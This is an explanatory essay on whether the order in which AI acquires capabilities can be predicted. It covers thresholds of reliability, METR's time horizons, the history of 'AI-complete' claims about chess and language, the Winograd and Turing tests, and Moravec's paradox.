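# Can the order in which AI acquires its capabilities be predicted? Language, code and general agency

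## What it means to predict the order of AI capabilities

The capability order of artificial intelligence (AI) is the sequence in which AI systems first reach stated levels of performance on different kinds of task. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997, about a quarter of a century before any program could talk sensibly on most subjects. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by an international team of experts, listed fluent conversation in many languages among AI's abilities but said that AI still could not do useful household work. Predicting the order means saying which ability will come next, and forecasters disagree about how far this is possible.

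People want to predict the order of AI capabilities for practical reasons. A school-leaver choosing between bookkeeping and plumbing would like to know which one AI will learn first. A government worried about computer crime would like to know whether AI will get good at breaking into systems before it gets good at defending them.

*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the order matters because early changes affect who holds power, what tools people have and what they think of AI, and these in turn affect how later changes go. The essay sketches three paths. In the first, AI changes little until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, and extremely capable systems arrive in a world much like the present one. In the second, AI workers spread through the economy first, and society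 learns by trial and error how to handle them, while large numbers of people lose their jobs and governments may struggle to keep up with industry. In the third, AI first changes how people find information and make decisions together, for better or worse. Each path calls for different preparations now. Forethought considers understanding these early changes at least as useful for guiding action as knowing when they will happen. It adds that people may be able to choose the order in part, since funders can speed up one technology ahead of another.

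An online essay, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, uses two imagined worlds to show why order matters. In the first, AI greatly speeds up research on making AI more capable in 2030, but speeds up research on making it safe only in 2032. In the second, AI speeds up safety research in 2030 and capabilities research in 2032, by which time researchers have solved the main safety problems. The second world looks a good deal safer, though only the order differs.

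Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that anyone needs such forecasts. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, he argues that new abilities take years to spread, which leaves time to react. His example is Waymo, which began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. Policymakers could have spent those years planning for the drivers who were likely to lose work. The argument is fair when harm comes from wide adoption, as with job losses, but weaker when a single company or criminal group could use an ability the week it appears.

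### Models, agents and tests

Most of the systems discussed here are built around a language model, a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce and work with text. In the first and most expensive stage of training, developers run an immense number of examples through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the output is wrong. Nobody writes the model's rules by hand. The trained model contains a broad range of information and can be used for many tasks.

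Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, and the training procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, which makes good ones more likely. Sometimes people judge the outputs. For other tasks, called verifiable tasks, a computer can quickly check the answer by itself, for example by running tests on a piece of code or checking whether a formal proof follows the rules of logic.

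An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using the result of each to choose the next. Developers usually build one by connecting a language model to tools such as a web browser and a memory. If someone wants the cheapest train to Lyon, an agent can look up the timetable, try another website if the first is down, and buy the ticket, whereas a language model on its own can only write an answer.

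A milestone is a task with a stated level of performance, so that one can say whether and when AI reached it. Forecasters need milestones because a prediction like "AI will understand language" is too vague to have a clear date. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks and scoring rules that researchers use to compare systems, make convenient but imperfect milestones. Bengio and colleagues warn that many models may have been trained on the test questions, and that scores from controlled tests often overstate how useful a system is in real work.

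### Three milestones

Language competence means reading, writing and conversing in ordinary language about as well as an educated adult. A system has it if it can read a tenant's lease, explain in plain words who pays for a broken boiler, and answer the tenant's follow-up questions. A program that spots the word "boiler" in a message and sends a standard reply does not meet this definition.

Code competence means being able to write working software, or repair faulty software, from a description. For example, if a customer complains that an online shop charges tax twice on returned goods, a code-competent system can find the fault in the shop's program and correct it without breaking anything else. This requires more than finishing a line that a programmer has begun to type, but much less than replacing a software engineer, whose job includes working out what the shop needs and taking responsibility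 for the result.

Agentic general intelligence means an agent that can pursue long, unfamiliar tasks across most fields about as well as a capable person. To open a branch of that shop in another country, for example, the agent would have to work for several months, learning the local rules, finding premises, hiring staff and changing the plan when a supplier failed. It would also have to do comparably well in unrelated fields, so an agent that can finish a full day's programming job but cannot manage anything similar elsewhere does not qualify.

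This last milestone is closely related to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term with no settled meaning. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997, and Shane Legg coined it again independently in 2001. Forecasters have since set different thresholds for it. One definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) requires a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Another requires a system that matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI might meet these two definitions years apart and could reach some other milestone in between.

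A definition can settle the order of capabilities before there is any evidence. Bengio and colleagues define AGI as equalling or surpassing human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Reading and programming are central cognitive tasks, so on that definition they can hardly come after AGI. The definition leaves open whether they come long before AGI or at the same time.

### Dates, order and dependence

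A date forecast is about when AI will first reach one milestone, for example that it will reach milestone A before 2035. An order forecast compares two milestones, for example that AI will reach A before B. A dependence claim is that no system could reach B without having A, so AI cannot reach B before A, however research goes. People often confuse these claims, which need different evidence.

A forecast can get the order of two capabilities right even when its dates are far off. If a forecaster expected A in 2040 and B in 2060, and they arrived in 2022 and 2027, the order would be right although the dates were wrong by 18 and 33 years. A forecaster who expected A in 2030 and B in 2031, and then saw B arrive first in 2030 and A in 2031, would have the order wrong despite missing each date by only a year. So a poor record on dates does not by itself show that the order is unpredictable. When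 Bengio and colleagues write that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge, they are talking about dates. The forecast in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* ranks ten areas of AI research by how soon AI will speed them up tenfold, and expressly gives no dates for them.

If capability B depends on capability A, A must appear first. But even if A always appears before B, the order alone does not show that B depends on A. Machines mastered chess before conversation, and nobody concludes that a machine must master chess in order to talk. It is much easier to refute a claim of dependence, since a single system that has B and lacks A is enough. The boldest claims of dependence concern tasks that researchers call AI-complete, meaning that they think these tasks are as hard as building general intelligence itself.

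Dependence also affects what we can infer from an early success. If B requires A, the arrival of B proves that A exists too, and anyone who sees a machine do B should prepare for whatever else A makes possible. If A has only tended to come first, the arrival of B is much weaker evidence. Forethought suggests asking a less strict, statistical question, which is whether the existence of one technology makes it likely that another already exists.

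### How the order depends on the threshold

Even when everyone agrees on the tasks, which one AI learns first depends on how well it must perform them. In an invented example, an AI system learns two office skills, answering customers' complaints and checking invoices against orders. Each skill's odds are the number of successes for every failure, so 50% reliability is odds of 1 to 1 and 99% is 99 to 1. Complaint-answering reaches 1 to 1 in year 0, and its odds double every year. Invoice-checking reaches 1 to 1 in year 2, but its odds grow eightfold every year, perhaps because a computer can check the answers, which speeds up training. Invoice-checking therefore reaches 99% reliability more than two years before complaint-answering, despite reaching 50% two years after it.

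| Year | Answering complaints | Checking invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 67% | 11% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 89% | 89% |
| 4 | 94% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 98.5% | 99.98% |
| 7 | 99.2% | over 99.99% |

Complaint-answering reaches 50% reliability two years before invoice-checking. The curves cross at year 3, and invoice-checking passes 99% after about 4.2 years, compared with about 6.6 for complaint-answering. In general, complaint-answering reaches odds of x to 1 after log₂ x years and invoice-checking after 2 + (log₂ x)/3 years. These times are equal when x is 8, which is about 89% reliability, so complaint-answering comes first only for thresholds below that. Which threshold matters depends on the use. A tool that is right half the time can be useful to a clerk who reads every draft before sending it, but not to a firm that pays invoices unread.

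Measurements of real systems show a similar effect. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reports a time horizon for each agent, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives the horizon at 80% success, which is much shorter. Bengio and colleagues reported horizons of just over two hours at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% for the best systems they covered. Those figures soon went out of date, and by May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Models can also rank differently at the two thresholds. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, noted that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a great horizon at 50% but only an average one at 80%.

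The lag between 50% and 99% reliability is uncertain. Ord's earlier model, in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. Doubling the length of the task then squares the chance of success, and the tasks an agent completes 99% of the time are about one seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. If both lengths doubled every seven months, agents would take about four years to go from 50% to 99% reliability on tasks of a given length.

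Ord has since accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk of failure falls as the task goes on, and falls faster for people than for AI agents. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon of one hour, the agent would therefore do better on shorter tasks and the person on longer ones. On Hamilton's estimates, the agent would succeed at about 84% of six-minute tasks and the person at 74%, while on ten-hour tasks the person would succeed about 20% of the time and the agent 6%. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the 99% horizon differ twentyfold, so nobody can yet say with much confidence when agents will reach 99% success on tasks of a given length.

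Agents with the same success rate can also differ in consistency. An agent that scores 50% might always succeed on half the tasks and always fail on the rest, or it might have an even chance of succeeding on each one. When METR ran an agent based on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency separately from success, along with other aspects of reliability, and found across 15 models that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The paper also points out that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its range, which means that the first system to reach a 99% milestone need not be the most capable one available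 at the time.

The date at which AI counts as having a capability also depends on how its work is scored. METR found that agents did substantially worse when their work was scored as a whole than when it was scored by automatic checks. A forecaster who counts code as working once it passes its tests will therefore give an earlier date for competence at coding than one who asks whether a maintainer would accept the code.

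### Four views of the order

Some researchers have held that certain tasks require general intelligence, so a machine able to do them could do nearly anything else a person can. Others expect the skills that are oldest in evolution to come last, based on Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that reasoning is comparatively easy for machines while perception and movement are hard. A more recent view is that capabilities arrive where there is plenty of data to learn from and a machine can check the answers. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, maintains that no known rule predicts which tasks will be easy for AI and which will be hard.

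## The view that some tasks need general intelligence first: chess and language

Before the computer age, humans were the only known chess players and speakers, so many researchers concluded that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess or use language. *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023), an essay on why AGI seems to recede as researchers approach it, describes the early reasoning that because everyone who could play chess was a general-purpose thinker, a machine would have to master thinking to play it.

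This inference is weak on its own, because people who play chess also have many traits that chess does not require, such as the ability to digest food. The argument is much stronger when it considers what the two activities involve. A chess player makes a plan, guesses the opponent's plan, remembers similar games and decides which continuations deserve thought. Conversation requires even more, because it can turn to any subject. To understand "She left her umbrella at home because the wedding was indoors", a listener has to know that umbrellas keep off rain and that rain does not fall indoors, and neither fact is in the sentence. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes general intelligence as common sense plus an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across many domains. Chess seems to use a good part of that, and conversation nearly all of it.

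The early history of AI also supported the argument. Bostrom recounts that when people claimed no machine could ever do some task, researchers would build a program that did it in a "microworld", a small, simplified version of the real setting. One such program, SHRDLU, followed typed English instructions and answered questions about a simulated world of blocks. But the methods behind these programs often failed on harder or more varied problems. It was reasonable to suspect that the programs lacked general intelligence, and that no amount of work on the single task would make up for it.

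If the argument is right, chess and conversation will come last, together with general intelligence, and the first machine to manage either will soon manage everything else.

### Where "AI-complete" came from

Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, credits the term "AI-complete" to Fanya Montalvo in the 1980s, citing Wikipedia. It is modelled on "NP-complete", the computer science term for a large family of problems, such as making a school timetable without clashes. Each of these problems can be translated into any other, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all.

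The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, had an entry for "AI-complete" by 1991. It defined an AI-complete problem as one whose solution presupposes human-level AI, and called such problems "just too hard". Its examples were seeing and using a natural language as well as a human does. The entry said that every attempt at these so far had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to require, even though they might look like separate modules. The *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* (1992) similarly argued that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system.

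People soon applied the word widely. Yampolskiy lists published suggestions that include machine translation, choosing the right sense of an ambiguous word, foreign policy and dreaming. Few of these came with anything like the recipes that give "NP-complete" its meaning. In 2003, Luis von Ahn and colleagues wanted puzzles that would keep automated programs out of websites. They counted a problem as hard if no current program could solve it and the AI community agreed that it was hard. That definition suited their purpose, but it measures researchers' opinion at one moment and is weak evidence of what solving the problem requires.

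Yampolskiy tried to supply the missing recipes. The paper imagines a "human oracle", a function that takes in any text and returns whatever answer any human mind could give. An AI problem is any problem the oracle can solve. A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and if a computer can quickly convert every other AI problem into it. ("Quickly" means in polynomial time, so that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.)

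The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, easily meets this definition because any problem a human mind can solve can be put to the machine as a question, and the machine's answer is the solution. Question answering also qualifies, since a machine that could answer any question the way a person does could also pass the test. Yampolskiy excludes chess because a board position can hold very little information, so the pieces can't be set up to make the best move amount to a medical diagnosis, for example.

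On this view, programming is "AI-hard", meaning at least as hard as the AI-complete problems. Someone with a perfect programming machine could ask it for a program that replies to each remark as an average person would, and that program would pass the Turing test. But a perfect programming machine would have to meet every stated and unstated requirement of any program that anyone might describe, which is much more than code competence, as defined earlier, requires.

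The same gap weakens the whole proof as a guide to the order in which AI acquires capabilities. The proof concerns a machine that can answer every question any person could, which makes it generally intelligent more or less by definition. The proof doesn't cover a machine that answers most ordinary questions well. Yampolskiy ran into this problem with IBM's Watson, which had recently beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson could already answer standalone questions, so the paper had to require questions that refer back to earlier ones.

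### What people predicted about chess

The best-known statement about chess comes from the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958). They wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". This claim is milder than later retellings suggest, because it concerns what the machine's builders would have understood. They did not write that the machine would be able to do anything besides play chess.

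In 1957, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. The three men's program, NSS, searched possible moves and used rules of thumb from chess strategy to reduce the number it had to consider. They expected to reach mastery by giving a program some of what a human player knows.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and would be as temperamental as people. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes the reply Hofstadter imagined from such a program when someone offers it a game: "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

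IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote his review between the two matches and already considered the prediction disproved. Deep Blue could beat almost anyone, yet it could not learn or answer simple questions about chess, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever move to a white one. This is a very clear test of whether chess depends on general intelligence, because Deep Blue had the skill but lacked nearly everything that the skill was supposed to require.

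Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about the importance of abstract thought. He argued that Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak, and that a reasoner who can do that has powers far beyond one who cannot. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that winning at chess requires such powers, and Deep Blue won a year later without them.

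In an interview excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter said that Deep Blue's good play tells us nothing about how people play. On that view, the hope of 1958 also failed, because IBM's engineers had built a successful chess machine but learned little about the human mind.

### Why search was enough

A chess program of this type chooses a move in three steps. It first lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth. It then scores each final position with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up the features of the position. A simple one counts 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and subtracts the opponent's total. Finally, the program works backwards from the scores using a rule called minimax, which assumes that the opponent will always choose the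 move that is worst for the program and that the program will always choose the move that is best for it.

Suppose White is considering castling, and Black's possible replies lead to scores of 0, +1 and +2 for White. Black will choose the first, so castling is worth 0. White next considers taking a knight with the queen. The first reply the program examines is Black's capture of the queen, which leaves White 6 points behind. Black may have an even better reply but doesn't have to choose a worse one, so taking the knight is worth at most −6. Castling is worth more, so the program can rule out taking the knight without examining Black's other replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the move that minimax would choose. The Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning* calls the combination of the two the best approach to chess programming.

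A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking eight half-moves ahead produces 35⁸ lines, or about 2.25 trillion. But the program can reject a move once it finds one good reply to it. If it always examines the best move first, it has to consider all 35 moves for one side but only one reply for the other. The count then falls to the order of 35 × 1 × 35 × 1 × 35 × 1 × 35 × 1, which is 35⁴, or about 1.5 million. Because the program has to do this from both players' sides, the exact minimum is 2 × 35⁴ − 1, which is about 3 million, or one line in every 750,000.

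Real programs do not know the best move in advance, but they can order moves reasonably well by trying captures first and using the results of shallower searches to decide what to examine next. If the ordering is bad, pruning saves almost no work.

The remaining progress came from faster hardware. In the late 1950s Alex Bernstein's program at IBM considered seven moves at each turn and looked four half-moves ahead. It took about eight minutes to examine the 2,401 final positions, or five a second. Deep Blue examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second, according to *Deep Blue* (2002), by its builders Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu. The table applies both speeds to a search of eight half-moves.

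| Method | Final positions | At 5 a second | At 200 million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax alone | 2.25 trillion | 14,000 years | 3 hours |
| Minimax with ideal pruning | 3 million | 7 days | 0.015 seconds |

A tournament player has about three minutes for each move. Neither pruning nor Deep Blue's speed alone would have been enough to search eight half-moves in that time, but together they made it possible with plenty of time to spare. This helps explain why researchers in the 1950s wrongly thought a chess machine would have to think more like a person. As the Computer History Museum notes, they recognised very early that brute-force search would not work on the hardware they had, so the inference was natural.

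Deep Blue contained a good deal of human knowledge, all of it about chess. Its evaluation function recognised roughly 8,000 features of a position, and its builders worked with grandmasters to improve it. The method also relies on conditions that chess meets. The rules define every legal move, both players can see the whole board, and a formula can give a fair idea of who is ahead. In a passage quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, John McCarthy, who organised the workshop that gave AI its name, observed that chess programs depend on the limited branching of the tree of moves.

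Search does much worse where those conditions fail. Bostrom gives the example of searching for a proof in a system with five axioms and one rule of inference. A program can find a five-line proof by trying all 3,125 combinations, but a 50-line proof would require trying about 9 × 10³⁴. Conversation has no list of legal replies and no simple formula for scoring them. So it was consistent to accept from Deep Blue that chess doesn't need general intelligence and still believe that language does.

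### Bostrom's claim about language

Bostrom took this position on language in 2014, although he knew how chess had turned out. *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), a set of notes on his book, summarises his view that tasks people find intellectually demanding, such as board games, had turned out to be easy for AI, while some that people find easy had proved hard. In the same chapter, he described language understanding as AI-complete. He argued that anyone who built an AI that understood natural language as well as a human adult would in all likelihood either have built an AI that could do everything else human intelligence can do, or be a very short step from one.

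The claim is more careful than Hofstadter's because it is stated as likely rather than certain, specifies an adult's understanding of language, and leaves room for a gap between language and other abilities. The argument for it is also better. People can put almost any intellectual problem into words, and a machine that fully understood a question about bridge design would seem to need to understand bridges.

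The weakness of this view is that there is no agreed way to tell whether a machine understands language. Researchers had proposed two tests, and machines have since done very well on both.

### Winograd schemas

In 1972 Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU, published a pair of sentences that differ by one verb. The first is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The second replaces "feared" with "advocated". "They" refers to the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second, but no rule of grammar explains why. Readers work it out from what councils and demonstrators usually want.

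In 2011, Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs. Levesque, Ernest Davis (the reviewer of Hofstadter's book) and Leora Morgenstern set out the design in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). Each question has two possible answers, so guessing earns about 50%. People should find the questions easy, and a program should not be able to answer them by looking up which words tend to occur together. A program has much less room to bluff than in the Turing test, because it cannot change the subject or make a joke.

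At first the test looked as hard as its designers had hoped. A contest in 2016 offered a prize for 90%, and the best entry scored 58%. In early 2019 OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-2, a language model trained only to predict the next word. Later that year *WinoGrande* reported 90% for a model called RoBERTa after training it on tens of thousands of new questions of the same type. People score in the low to middle 90s.

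RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, passed a test of common sense in language, even though it cannot hold a conversation and lacks most other language skills as well as general intelligence. Deep Blue similarly succeeded at chess without general intelligence, though it relied on search, while RoBERTa learned from a great deal of text.

Part of the explanation is that some of the questions were easier than they looked. If a tree falls through a roof and someone wants "it" removed, a model can guess that "it" is the tree because people write about removing trees more often than about removing roofs. Sakaguchi and colleagues used an algorithm to filter such clues out of a new set of about 44,000 questions. The best model scored 79% on these, compared with 94% for people. Models soon did better on this harder set too, and OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023.

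### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years the average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this version of the test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their questioners, students and paid online participants, chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knows internet slang, questioners took it for the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time, far below Turing's 70%. With the same instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 passed for the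 human 56% of the time.

Other results from the experiment show that the score follows intelligence only loosely. Without the instruction to play a character, GPT-4.5 passed for human in only 36% of conversations, although its knowledge and reasoning were the same. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, passed in 23%, while GPT-4o, a far more capable model given only the basic instructions, passed in 21%. Questioners seem to have judged mostly whether a chat partner sounded like a person, and writing style can be enough for that.

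Turing's test lets the questioner ask about anything, and Yampolskiy's proof depends on that freedom. In practice, a five-minute test leaves time for only a handful of questions, so a machine can pass it despite gaps that a week of questions would expose. The 2025 result therefore does not refute the proof, but it does show that the test people can actually run is much easier to pass than the one in the proof.

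### Two meanings of "AI-complete"

Calling a task "AI-complete" can mean two things. The first is that nobody will solve the task before general AI exists. This is a prediction about the order of discoveries, and one early success refutes it. The second is that anyone who had a solution could readily turn it into general AI, which could be true even if the solution came well before general AI.

Both the waiting claim and the conversion claim fail for chess. Deep Blue arrived long before general AI, and nobody could turn it into a program that did much beyond chess. People could have foreseen that the conversion claim would fail. A sceptic in 1958 could have asked how a perfect chess player would help anyone write a letter, and there was no good answer. The waiting claim was harder to judge in advance because it depended on whether someone would find a way to play chess without general intelligence,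 and it is difficult to rule out such a method before anyone has found it. Whether people can see how to do a task without general intelligence depends on what they know at the time, and Newell, Shaw and Simon knew less than IBM did in 1997.

Whether the waiting claim is true of language depends on the threshold. Language models could explain a lease and answer follow-up questions years before agents could finish long pieces of work, so the claim is false if the threshold is that kind of competence. A defender can reply that these models did not really understand language as well as an adult, and early chat models did make mistakes about simple situations that few adults would make. But if "real" understanding means getting everything right that an adult would, on every subject and over any length of time, then it includes general intelligence by definition. The claim is then true but useless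 as a forecast, because no one could observe language understanding arriving before general intelligence.

The conversion claim has done better. Language models had unusually broad abilities, and a single model could translate, summarise contracts, explain chemistry and write code. The same models could also serve as the core of agents, whereas Deep Blue made no comparable contribution to general AI. In this respect Bostrom was right to treat language differently from chess.

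*The AI Progress Paradox* was sceptical about this breadth. It attributed GPT-4's very good result on a school biology examination to shallow reasoning over a vast store of knowledge. It compared the model's successes to a tennis player's tournament wins, which tell us little about how the player would do in the Tour de France. It argued that examinations and summaries are short tasks that need no context or revision. The essay put AGI decades away and saw no reason to think that larger models of the same kind would gain a long-term memory.

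The comparison was fair to the models of 2023 but predicted later progress poorly. Developers gave language models tools and external memory, and with a good deal of extra training on longer tasks, the models learned to work as agents. By May 2026, METR was running out of tasks long enough to measure the best of them.

How much that extra training weakens the conversion claim depends on what "readily" means. Working reliably through a long task is much harder than answering a question well, and getting from one to the other took years of further research and large sums of money. Bostrom gives no figure for his "very short step". A few years is short compared with the seven decades since AI research began, but long for anyone who expected fluent conversation and general ability to arrive together.

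The models' breadth may also come from their training text, which covered nearly every subject. They could have learned language and many other things from that text without the one producing the other. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li tested something close to this in *TinyStories* (2023). They trained very small models, some with fewer than 10 million adjustable connections, on simple stories that used only words a young child would know. The models wrote fluent and mostly coherent stories but had none of a large model's wide knowledge. Their command of language was well short of an adult's, so the result does not refute Bostrom, but it suggests that fluency alone does not bring general ability and that a model's abilities depend heavily on what it learns about.

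The conversion claim has another limit, even for a perfect solver, because the human oracle in Yampolskiy's proof only takes in and produces text. A machine that matched the oracle could tell a plumber which joint to loosen and why, but it would still need a robot to reach under the sink and loosen it. The argument from language gives no reason to expect such a robot soon.

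## Moravec's paradox: the view that skills old in evolution come last

Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that the older a skill is, the harder it is for engineers to match, because natural selection has had longer to improve it. A plumber, for example, needs sight, balance and touch to work under a sink, and arithmetic to write the invoice. The physical skills are older than arithmetic, since monkeys have them too but cannot add up a bill. Computers were doing arithmetic in the 1950s but still cannot fix the pipes.

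### Moravec's argument

Moravec noticed the pattern while trying to make computers see. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a 1978 essay, he wrote that the hardest tasks to automate were the ones people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning. In a passage from his book *Mind Children* (1988) that Narayanan quotes in *AI as Normal Technology*, he wrote that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

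*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) traces the comparison to a disappointment in the early 1970s. Researchers at MIT and Stanford had programs that proved theorems and solved calculus problems about as well as first-year college students. When they attached cameras and robot arms to the same computers, the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, often failed completely, and did much worse than a six-month-old child. Twenty years later the gap was still there. Two machines from Carnegie Mellon played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but the best robot available for moving the pieces was complicated and unreliable.

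Moravec's explanation is that our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became very good at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. We fail to notice this difference in ability because almost everyone can see and walk, while few people play chess well. In 1991 Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense.

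Narayanan doubts this account, partly because abstract reasoning may not be separable from the older skills it relies on. But the account does predict that machines will master the newest human skills first and the oldest last.

### Computing speed and the rising flood

Moravec expected computers to become capable of perception once they were fast enough, and he estimated the speed they would need. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1 million × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes 100 trillion. Moravec expected home computers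 to reach that speed before 2030.

Moravec also used computing speed to explain why AI had made so little progress. Computers improved enormously between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second throughout, because research groups multiplied and bought cheaper machines. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines for the publicity, and chess programs kept improving.

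The 1998 paper explicitly forecasts the order in which machines will acquire human abilities. Moravec pictures these abilities as a landscape in which the high ground stands for what people do best. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks. Growing computer power is a flood that slowly covers the land. The water had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier and had reached the foothills by 1998. At that rate, it would cover the peaks by about 2048.

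Moravec's forecast got an important part of the order wrong. He ranked social interaction as hard for machines as hand-eye coordination, and expected them to talk as intelligently as any human on any subject only once they had mastered the hardest human skills. Language models could hold a sensible conversation on most subjects by the early 2020s, when robots' hands were still very clumsy. Machines' common sense, which Moravec grouped with perception, has also improved much faster than their dexterity.

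In a published exchange with Moravec (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson questioned the emphasis on computer speed. He pointed out that researchers in the fields with the slowest progress blamed a shortage of knowledge that someone had to put into the machine. If they were right, there was no particular reason to expect abilities in those fields to keep pace with faster computers.

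The failure of Moravec's own timetable for robots supports Hanson. In 1991 Moravec expected the first all-purpose robots to need about a billion operations a second and to arrive between 2000 and 2010. They would clean bathrooms, cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients and tune up cars. Robots of the 2010s would learn as a small mammal does, those of the 2020s would rehearse their actions in a simulated world, and those of the 2030s would reason like people. By his later figures, AI programs already had half a billion instructions a second available in 1998, and the number was doubling every year. Computers therefore became fast enough on time, but nobody managed to build the robots, because Moravec had still underestimated how hard perception and movement would be.

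### Erdil's version

Ege Erdil, who was a researcher at Epoch AI, strengthened the argument in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). He accepts that evolution matters but argues that a skill's age cannot be the whole explanation. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do.

The new argument begins with how much information parents can pass on in their genes. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If recording the strength of each one takes one byte, the brain holds 100 terabytes. The genome has three billion base pairs, which Erdil counts as about 400 megabytes, though at two bits per pair it would be 750. Either way, recording every connection would take more than 100,000 times the space available. The genome can therefore specify only general features, such as the brain's overall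 structure, its method of learning and some basic instincts, and everyone has to learn the rest after birth.

Evolution's role was therefore closer to designing a language model's network and deciding how it will learn than to training it. The brain's training takes place during a person's life. Erdil estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second. A person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30, so the brain does the equivalent of 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations in that time.

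Leading AI systems already used at least as much computation as this in 2024, and far more data than anyone encounters in a lifetime. If they had learned as efficiently as the brain does, they would have been better than people at everything. They were not, so the brain must have better ways of learning some tasks. It is much worse at others. For example, nobody can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer questions about them.

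Erdil looks for the brain's advantage over AI in skills that are both old and very valuable for survival and reproduction, because natural selection is slow and improves only what affects how many descendants an animal leaves. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from expressing itself well when others cannot understand it, so selection did little to improve communication until human culture began to develop quickly. The kind of reasoning that sets people apart from chimpanzees is too recent for selection to have improved it much. AI should therefore catch up with people sooner in reasoning and language than in handling objects.

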